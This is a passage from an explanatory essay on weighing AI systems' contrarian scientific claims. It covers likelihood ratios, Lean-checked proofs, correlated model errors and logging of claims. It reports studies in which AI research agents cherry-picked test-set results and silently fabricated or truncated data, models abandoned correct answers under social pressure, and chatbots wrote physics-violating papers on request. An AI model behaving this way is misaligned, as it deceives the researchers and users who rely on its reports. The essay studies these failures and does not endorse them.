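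The model published no answer to the other 3,600 or so problems, so they don't count as false claims. A better measure of error is how many manuscripts failed. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew the three on 7 October because of a sign error, which ruined an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. That is 0.4 per cent of the 722, and Leech and colleagues mention 14 others that needed repairs. The true error rate may be higher, since hardly anyone had read the papers. Aaronson wrote that week in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that nearly all the proofs apparently had yet to be understood by any human. About 42 per cent of the results came with a complete Lean certificate, and none of the three withdrawn manuscripts had one.

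It is harder to say how many conjectures the model overturned that experts had believed. Of the 372 results, 78 (21 per cent) are counterexamples, but that count is a poor measure because a counterexample does not always contradict expert belief. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) lists, for example, a nine-dimensional counterexample to Borsuk's conjecture, which concerns cutting a shape into smaller pieces. Kalai and Jeff Kahn had already disproved that conjecture in higher dimensions in 1993, so nobody still thought it was true in general.

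Some of the surprises were new methods or proofs rather than counterexamples. In 1971 Strassen and Arnold Schönhage conjectured that multiplying two *n*-digit numbers takes at least about *n* log *n* steps, and the release includes a method that takes slightly fewer. In 2007 Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg asked whether a quantum computer with access to a suitable table of yes-or-no answers could quickly carry out any operation on its quantum bits. The model proved that it can, and Aaronson says most specialists had expected the opposite.

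Aaronson also describes two results that surprised fewer people. Hardly anyone doubted that a computer with very little memory gains nothing essential from making random choices. The Unique Games Conjecture, about how closely computers can approximate the best answer to hard problems, divided the field. His wife, the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz, had spent much of her career trying to prove it and never doubted it.

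| Result in 2026 | What specialists had expected | Did it contradict most of them? |
|---|---|---|
| The unit distance conjecture is false | Many believed it | Probably |
| The Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions | Poorly documented | Unclear |
| A table of answers makes any quantum operation quick | Most expected the opposite | Yes |
| The Unique Games Conjecture is true | Divided | No |
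| Coin tosses add nothing when memory is very small | Hardly anyone doubted it | No |
| The matrix multiplication exponent is 9/4 | Many expected 2 | Probably |
| The polynomial Hirsch conjecture is false | Divided, and most would not bet | No |
| The Riemann hypothesis is true | Nearly all believed it | No |

Three of the eight results contradicted the usual expectation, but the eight are well known and surprising results get more attention, so the share across the whole October release could easily be lower. If half of the 78 counterexamples contradicted most specialists, and no other results did, the share would be 39 out of 372, or about 10 per cent. Even an exact count would cover only the problems the model could solve, and conjectures with a findable counterexample may be easier to settle than true ones.

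Newer results have the same gap in the record. In December, NEWSru.co.il's *OpenAI заявила об опровержении четырехмерного аналога гипотезы Пуанкаре с помощью ИИ* (2026) reported that an OpenAI model had disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which holds that a four-dimensional sphere has only one smooth form. Topologists had been proposing possible counterexamples for decades, so many may not have been surprised.

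### Why belief in a conjecture is weaker than consensus

Even 10 per cent would be well above the 1 to 5 per cent suggested earlier for denials of well-tested scientific claims. A higher rate is unsurprising, since mathematicians who believe a conjecture have usually seen it hold only in the cases they can examine, which may be unrepresentative.

In 1914, the British mathematician J. E. Littlewood gave the classic warning that a pattern can hold in every case checked and still fail. A standard formula for estimating how many primes there are below a given number had come out too high every time anyone checked, but Littlewood proved that it must sometimes come out too low. This probably first happens at a number with more than 300 digits, far beyond the reach of ordinary checking. Checking cases would have helped even less with the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. Huiberts reports an AI's estimate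 that the smallest solid in OpenAI's construction has 10^(10^19) dimensions.

Littlewood later applied the same suspicion to the Riemann hypothesis and wrote that he believed it was false, despite the numerical evidence. He was wrong, so distrusting such evidence doesn't reliably predict which conjectures will fail.

Tested claims in science are usually less likely to hide an error than unproved conjectures in mathematics, because a mistake about something like the charge of the electron would soon disrupt other work. Mathematicians do build on unproved conjectures, but they label the results as conditional, and a false conjecture can go unnoticed for a long time because it doesn't disrupt that work.

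### Why a checked proof outweighs expert opinion

Suppose specialists give a claim only a 1 per cent chance of being true. Suppose also that an AI system would produce a computer-checked proof for 1 in 10 true claims of this kind, and that a false claim would get one by mistake only 1 time in 100,000. The likelihood ratio is then:

0.1 ÷ 0.00001 = 10,000

Specialists gave the claim a 1 per cent chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 99. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10,000 raises those odds to about 101 to 1, or 99 per cent. If the specialists had given the claim 1 chance in 1,000, the same evidence would still raise it to about 91 per cent. The best signs that a dissenter will prove right have a likelihood ratio of about 5, which would raise the 1 per cent claim only to about 5 per cent.

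An ordinary written proof falls in between. If mistaken proofs of false claims look convincing 1 time in 100, the ratio is 10 and the claim's probability rises to about 9 per cent. Specialists were therefore sensible to ignore most of the claimed answers to P versus NP on Woeginger's list, but would be wrong to ignore a Lean certificate.

The main remaining risk is that the computer has checked a slightly different statement from the one the paper claims. Four days after the October release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. For the result on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, the formal statement is nine lines long and uses Lean's standard definition of the function, so a specialist can compare it with the usual wording without reading the 199-page paper.

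### Laboratory science and medicine

No program can certify a claim about patients or materials, so when a computer system's output contradicts doctors, somebody has to find out where the pattern in its data came from.

In the 1990s researchers trained several systems on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients would die. One produced a rule that patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients, although doctors consider asthma a danger in pneumonia. The doctors were right about the danger, but asthma patients in the records did die less often, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the extra treatment saved many of them. If a hospital had used the rule to decide whom to send home, it would have withheld that treatment from patients who needed it.

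In 2018 Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google reported that a neural network could tell men from women in photographs of the back of the eye, scoring 0.97 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Eye doctors knew of no difference that would allow this. A group at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London confirmed the finding in 2021 with a network it had trained itself. Doctors had never tested whether such a difference existed, so the result overturned an assumption rather than a consensus, much as Wu's experiment overturned the assumption that the laws of physics treat left and right alike.

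In both cases the computer system only made predictions, and people worked out what they implied. At the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in California, software also interpreted the results, identifying each product from its X-ray pattern. In 2023 the lab's team reported that it had made 41 new compounds in 17 days. The chemists Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop and their colleagues reanalysed the X-ray patterns and concluded that none of the compounds was new. About two thirds were probably known materials whose atoms were arranged less regularly than the software had assumed.

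These are well-known cases that nobody selected at random, so they can't give a success rate for AI claims in empirical science.

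## Which signs carry over to scientific claims made by AI

A contrarian AI claim is a scientific claim that an AI system makes against the view of the relevant experts. When it comes with a proof that a computer can check, as many of the 2026 results in mathematics did, nobody needs other signs that it is right. But suppose a system analyzes a million hospital records and concludes that a common heart drug does harm. No program can certify that conclusion, and a trial might take five years. Until a trial is finished, people can only look for the signs they use to judge human dissenters, but people developed those signs without AI systems in mind.

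The table repeats the likely ratios for specialists who dissent, adds two signs that depend on effort or sacrifice, and gives guesses at the ratios for AI systems. All the figures are judgements.

| Sign | Human specialist | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Other laboratories replicate the effect and it gets stronger | About 5 | About 5 |
| People outside the team confirm a risky prediction | About 5 | About 5, if the outcome is newer than the training data |
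| Separate lines of evidence agree on an amount | 3–5 | 3–5 |
| The programme is progressive | 2–3 | 2–3 |
| Few people have directly tested the consensus | About 2 | About 2 |
| The claim explains the evidence for the old view | About 2 | 1–2 |
| A new instrument or kind of data | 1–2 | 1–2 |
| Supporters of the consensus depend on one another | 1–2 | 1–2 |
| A known mechanism | 1–2 | About 1 |
| The dissenter risks a career or persists for years | 1–2 | About 1 |
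| Fluent writing and command of the literature | About 1, but useful for screening out the untrained | About 1, and no use for screening |

Two signs carry over unchanged because they don't depend on who disputes the consensus: whether anyone has tested it, and whether its supporters all rely on one theory. A plausible mechanism was already weak evidence for a claim, and from an AI it is no evidence, because a language model can produce one for almost anything in a minute. The model can explain why the experts went wrong just as easily, but people can at least check that explanation against the old evidence.

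### Replication, predictions and new data

A replication is as convincing for an AI system's claim as for a person's, because the result doesn't depend on who had the idea. Replication may even matter more for the system's claim, because the first result is weaker evidence. A system can analyse a set of records in thousands of ways overnight, while a person might try a handful. If there is no real effect and each analysis has a 5 per cent chance of showing one, 20 independent analyses will produce at least one false finding about 64 per cent of the time. A second team that tests only the reported finding, on new patients, still has a 5 per cent chance of a false positive.

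Some AI systems select their results in this way. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two open-source systems that plan experiments, run them and write the paper. The task was an invented puzzle about strings of coloured shapes, so neither system could have seen the answer before. Both systems favoured experiments that scored well on the test data, which researchers are supposed to save for a final check, even when those experiments did badly on the other data. Both also sometimes made up a dataset, or used only part of the one supplied, without mentioning it in their papers.

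Predictions by AI need an extra condition, because a model trained on modern textbooks can "predict" the magnetic stripes on the sea floor from having read about them. Telling it to ignore what it knows works badly, so a prediction counts only if the outcome is newer than the training data and the people who check the outcome don't know what the system expects.

New data is about as useful a sign for AI claims as for human ones. AI systems can find patterns in records that no specialist has time to read, as the network that learned to tell men from women by photographs of their retinas did. But the misleading rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia also came from a large new dataset.

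### Persistence and career risk

A scientist who contradicts her colleagues may lose grants and promotion, so she probably believes her claim and has probably checked it. Her willingness to take that risk is not strong evidence that the claim is true, since Duesberg's career also suffered for his mistaken view, which he held until he died. An AI system risks nothing because it has no job to lose, and producing another claim takes its user very little effort. Whoever publishes the claim takes on some of the risk. A company that may have to withdraw a paper publicly, as OpenAI did in October, will presumably check it more carefully than an anonymous user would.

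Whether a language model persists in a claim depends largely on its training and on what other people type. Tang and Lin (2026), in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, asked five models 1,989 yes-or-no questions in medicine, science and law, each with a passage meant to settle the answer. They then told the model that another assistant disagreed, without giving a reason. One of the models, GPT-4o-mini, dropped 10 per cent of its correct answers, and 16.9 per cent when they described the other assistant as a specialist.

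Changing an answer is good if the answer was wrong, so Tang and Lin worked out when revision helps. If a model starts with a share *a* of its answers correct, revision raises its accuracy only if:

rate of changing wrong answers ÷ rate of changing correct answers > *a* ÷ (1 − *a*)

A model that is right 90 per cent of the time gains accuracy from revising its answers only if it is more than nine times as likely to change a wrong answer as a correct one. None of the five models tested reached the ratio it needed, and their accuracy fell by between 1.9 and 16.1 percentage points. In a smaller test of four newer models, only Claude Opus 4.8 reached the ratio it needed.

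Still, all five models changed wrong answers more readily than correct ones, so persistence is weak evidence that an answer is right. If a model drops 17 per cent of its correct answers and 34 per cent of its wrong ones, sticking to an answer has a likelihood ratio of 0.83 ÷ 0.66, or about 1.3. That would raise a claim's chance of being right from 1 per cent to 1.3 per cent.

### Fluency and command of the literature

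Gravitational wave physicists used to ignore some papers partly because the style was wrong. This saved them time because writing like a physicist took years of training. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measured how far AI has weakened such signals, using 2.1 million preprints (papers posted before peer review) from 2018 to June 2024. Papers with more complex prose were more likely to end up in a journal or conference if they were written without AI, but less likely to if their abstracts showed traces of AI. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine learning conference showed the same reversal. The AI detection method is imperfect, and some reviewers may dislike the style itself, but complex prose no longer indicates good work.

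Dissenters can now also cite the literature correctly without having read it, because language models can survey it for them. Cheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?*, used language models to sort nearly 18,000 highly cited papers on superconductivity. The models scored each paper's support for nine rival explanations of why some materials carry current without resistance at unusually high temperatures, a question physicists have argued about for decades.

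Harry Collins, one of the sociologists who studied fringe physics, has since tested how well a chatbot can present it. In *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) set up two versions of ChatGPT, based on GPT-5.1, and gave each ten papers from viXra, the archive with almost no filter. One set was about gravitational waves and the other about the fine-structure constant, a number close to 1/137 that measures the strength of the electromagnetic force and that nobody has derived from a deeper theory. The team told the chatbots to treat the papers as authoritative, not to compare them with mainstream work, and not to give references that would lead back to viXra. They did not retrain the model, and choosing the papers took about ten hours per subject.

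Two physicists on the team marked the answers out of ten. Ordinary ChatGPT scored between 6 and 10 on every answer and averaged 7.9. On gravitational waves, the chatbot with the viXra papers scored between 0 and 2 and averaged 1.4. On the fine-structure constant, both physicists gave its first answer 1 and its next three answers 0. It had claimed, for example, that an exact formula links the constant to a number from crystal physics, a match the physicists regard as a coincidence. The same physicists had chosen the papers and written the questions, but that can hardly explain so large a gap. The other team members admitted they could not have told the good answers from the bad ones without help.

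This affects the base rate more than the likelihood ratios. In the earlier illustration of 100 specialists and 10,000 outsiders, a reader who can tell the groups apart by their writing can concentrate on the specialists, who each have a 1 per cent chance of being right. If the writing doesn't distinguish them, the reader has to give everyone the same chance, about 0.02 per cent. Kusumegi and colleagues expect editors to rely more on authors' names and institutions, which would make it even harder for an unknown dissenter who is right to get a hearing.

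### Agreement among models

A surprising answer is fairly good evidence when a hundred chemists repeat the calculation and all get it, but a model that gives the same answer a hundred times may be repeating one mistake. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and two smaller versions of it, with 50 attempts at each question. On 77 per cent of hard multiple-choice science questions, at least 80 per cent of GPT-4.1's attempts agreed, and the answer they agreed on was wrong 48 per cent of the time. GPT-4.1 dates from 2025 and newer models make fewer mistakes on such questions, but a contrarian claim by definition concerns a question whose answer nobody can look up.

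Using models from different companies helps less than one might hope. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked AI judges which of two answers was better and measured how often they made the same mistakes. If *n* judges have an average correlation of *ρ* between their errors, they carry about as much information as this many independent judges:

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

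Ten judges built from five small models had a correlation of 0.206, which makes them worth about 3.5. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had a correlation of 0.56:

3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4

With that correlation, even a million judges would provide less information than two independent ones. The leading models were right over 90 per cent of the time, but they tended to be wrong together. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. On one of its datasets, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time.

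*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) is more optimistic. It had a panel of separately trained models solve each competition mathematics problem once. The panel's most common answer was right up to 20 percentage points more often than the most common answer from repeated runs of one model. The paper attributes this to different models making different mistakes, which leaves the right answer as the most common one. This is plausible in a competition where an answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999. It works less well for whether a drug causes heart attacks, because there is only one possible wrong answer and every mistaken model would give it.

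Agreement between models from different companies provides some evidence for a claim, perhaps a likelihood ratio of 2, but agreement among copies of one model provides almost none. Rerunning one model can still show that a claim was probably an accident of sampling, for example if the model reaches it in only 3 runs out of 100.

### How rarely models expect nothing to happen

Language models may also differ from people in how often they dissent. For *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) extracted the puzzle addressed by each of 121,640 recent preprints, mostly in biology and medicine. They asked 26 language models for hypotheses about these puzzles and compared their answers with the preprint authors' own hypotheses. In 0.8 per cent of preprints, the authors proposed that an expected effect was absent, for instance that a treatment makes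 no difference. Every model proposed this far less often. In 90.6 per cent of the preprints whose authors proposed an absent effect, none of the models did.

Predicting that an expected effect is absent is close to a bare denial, which is the kind of dissent most likely to be right. Models apparently avoid such predictions and instead claim that something new is going on. Bao and colleagues suggest that the models learned this from journals, which seldom publish negative results. They acknowledge that comparing models with a paper's authors is a little unfair, because the authors may have had early results that the models lacked. But the gap remained when the models received the paper's whole introduction or could search the web.

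The scientists who wrote the preprints then rated the AI hypotheses for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, and said how willing they were to pursue them. 5,259 scientists supplied 25,139 usable sets of ratings. Bao and colleagues asked three AI judges to rate the same hypotheses on the same nine-point scale. The scientists rated weak ideas harshly, while the AI judges scored nearly every hypothesis just above the middle of the scale. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was never above 0.35, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Encouraging the judges to use extreme scores barely changed this. One judge gave AI hypotheses an average of 6.67 for novelty and the scientists' own hypotheses 4.36, a preference the scientists' ratings did not support.

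Approval from an AI judge is therefore very weak evidence for a contrarian AI claim. The scientists weren't neutral either. They knew the hypotheses came from AI, and the most cited among them were less willing than others to pursue an idea, even when they rated it just as highly. The models were also general-purpose and had a single attempt, so a system built for research might propose absent effects more often.

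### Two readings of a rare dissent

If a model hardly ever contradicts experts, one might take notice when it does, as one would with a cautious colleague. This is right only if the model is more reluctant to contradict experts who are correct than experts who are mistaken. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 consensus claims are false:

| Model | Disputes true claims | Disputes false claims | Share of its dissent that is right |
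|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicts often | 5% (495) | 20% (20) | 4% |
| Contradicts rarely, with judgement | 0.1% (10) | 2% (2) | 17% |
| Contradicts rarely, at random | 0.1% (10) | 0.1% (0.1) | 1% |

The second and third models are almost equally reluctant to dissent, but only the second one's dissent is informative. Bao and colleagues measured how often models propose that an effect is absent but not how often those proposals were right, so their results can't show which of the two a real model resembles.

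Forecasts give a rough idea of how often an AI that disagrees with a consensus is right. *TimeSeek* (2026) compared language models with prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price shows how likely the bettors think each one is. A Claude model differed from the market by more than 20 percentage points in 303 cases. Among these, it did better than the market in 81 per cent of the cases where the bettors were evenly split, but in only 20 per cent of those where they strongly agreed. Even 20 per cent may not be bad. If the market gives an event a 10 per cent chance and such events happen 10 per cent of the time, someone who always says 40 per cent will beat the market in only one case in ten. Experts who share a scientific consensus should be harder to beat than bettors who agree on a price, because the bettors haven't tested anything.

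The other reading is that the user led the model to the claim. Collins and colleagues asked various chatbots to write up an imaginary discovery for a physics journal, in which gravitational waves had revealed a black hole and a neutron star ten times as heavy as the Sun. Neutron stars can't be heavier than about 2.5 Suns, but only one or two chatbots pointed this out. The others presumably wrote a paper that contradicted accepted physics because someone had asked for one. The forum post *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* warns that a growing number of people wrongly believe they have made a discovery with a chatbot's help. Its writer thinks they far outnumber the people who have really made one, but gives no count.

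A user's doubts alone may not be enough to move a model away from the scientific consensus. In *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (July 2026), Cheon asked three small open models about climate change, vaccines and evolution, sometimes adding that the user was sceptical. None generally responded to scepticism by presenting the science as one view among several. On climate, Llama's answers used nearly three times as much language asserting the consensus when the user was strongly sceptical. Qwen's used somewhat more, in a softer tone. Mistral's hardly changed, apparently because the model barely detected the scepticism. Using the other two models' internal activity, Cheon could tell sceptical prompts from neutral ones perfectly, but with Mistral's the figure was only 72 per cent.

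Llama, however, corrected myths about vaccines slightly less firmly when the user was sceptical. Its answers about climate started at an average score of 2.63. Over five turns of growing pressure, its statements of fact weakened by 0.38 points, but its corrections of myths became firmer. These models are far smaller than the leading ones, and Cheon used few questions for the longer conversations, so the results may not hold for the systems most people use.

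The second reading seems the safer default when someone reports a claim after a long conversation, because that person may have pushed the model for hours and will show only the last answer. The first is more plausible when a system reaches the claim from a neutral question. An outsider can partly check which reading applies by asking the model again in new conversations, once neutrally and once as if the user believed the consensus. If the dissent disappears, the user was probably its source. If it survives, the model didn't make the claim to please someone, though the claim could still be wrong.

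### A thousand contrarian claims

Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 contrarian claims, of which 10 are true, and a sign appears in 80 per cent of the true claims and 5 per cent of the false ones. The sign's likelihood ratio is then 16. This is much higher than the ratio for any sign in the table, but a good clinical trial has the same ratio if it detects 80 per cent of real effects and gives a false positive 5 per cent of the time.

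The trial flags 8 of the 10 true claims and about 50 of the 990 false ones:

8 ÷ (8 + 49.5) ≈ 14%

Most flagged claims are still false. A second sign again adds less the more it overlaps with the first:

| Signs present | True claims | False claims | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| None considered | 10 | 990 | 1% |
| First sign | 8 | 49.5 | 14% |
| First sign and an independent second | 6.4 | 2.5 | 72% |
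| First sign and a partly overlapping second | 7.2 | 14.9 | 33% |
| First sign and a wholly overlapping second | 8 | 49.5 | 14% |

The independent sign could be a second trial, run by another team on other patients. A wholly overlapping sign could be another copy of the model that reads the first trial's report and agrees with it. In the partly overlapping case, among claims that show the first sign, the second appears in 90 per cent of the true ones and 30 per cent of the false ones. This might happen if two teams used the same faulty blood test.

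Requiring claims to pass both trials means missing 3.6 of the 10 true ones. A claim with a 14 per cent chance of being true is therefore often well worth pursuing, even though it is too unlikely to accept.

The result also depends on the assumption that 10 of the 1,000 claims are true. Because a system can generate claims so easily, its users could ask for 10,000 instead, and the extra ones would probably be worse. If only 1 claim in 1,000 were true, passing the first trial would raise a claim's chance of being true to 1.6 per cent, and passing both would raise it to about 20 per cent. Nobody yet knows which of these base rates is closer to that of any real system.

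### Logging every claim

It should be possible to measure how often AI systems are right when they dissent from scientific consensus, because a computer can record every such claim before anyone knows whether it is true. That gives the total number of claims, which is needed to calculate the rate. Historians don't have this total for human dissenters. They can't count the provincial doctors whose theories of disease were wrong, for example, because nobody kept their papers.

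Researchers could also use the log to measure how much the signs help, instead of guessing, if they tested a random sample of the claims. If they tested only claims with a promising sign, they would find that 14 per cent were true but couldn't compare that with the rate among claims without it, which in the example is about 0.2 per cent (2 of about 942). If 10 of 1,000 randomly sampled claims were true, the estimated base rate would be between about 0.5 and 1.8 per cent, far more precise than any estimate for human dissenters. Testing 1,000 claims in clinical trials would cost too much, but robots like those that measured drugs' effects on genes could do it for some questions in biology.

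Mathematicians have begun to record AI's failures as well as its successes. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom quote Terence Tao's complaint that "Successes are announced and failures are not", from the July 2026 lecture on which *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) is based. They call the announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator". To measure a success rate, they chose 68 open problems associated with Paul Erdős and gave five AI systems one attempt at each, with up to $300 to spend per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3 per cent), and the others solved none. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reports a success rate of 1 to 2 per cent in an earlier public database of AI attempts at Erdős problems. These are rates of solving problems, so they can't serve as base rates for contrarian claims, but the same method would work for those claims.

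Logs also make individual claims easier to judge. Luo and colleagues had a language model check the work of AI research systems for faults such as selective reporting. Its judgements were correct 51 per cent of the time, about chance, when it had only the finished paper, and 74 per cent of the time when it had the system's logs and code. They recommend that journals require the logs and code.

A useful log would include the prompts, the model version and the number of analyses the model tried, so that readers could see whether a user had pushed for the answer. It should count a claim once, even if the model repeats it to thousands of people. Companies would have to publish the whole log rather than a selection, which many won't want to do, but leave out users' private conversations. That would exclude many of the claims that users had led a model to make, so the published rate would probably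 overstate how often such claims prove right. Companies also replace their models every few months, while a medical claim can take ten years to settle. By then hardly anyone would still use the model in the log, and researchers would have to judge how far its record applied to its successors.
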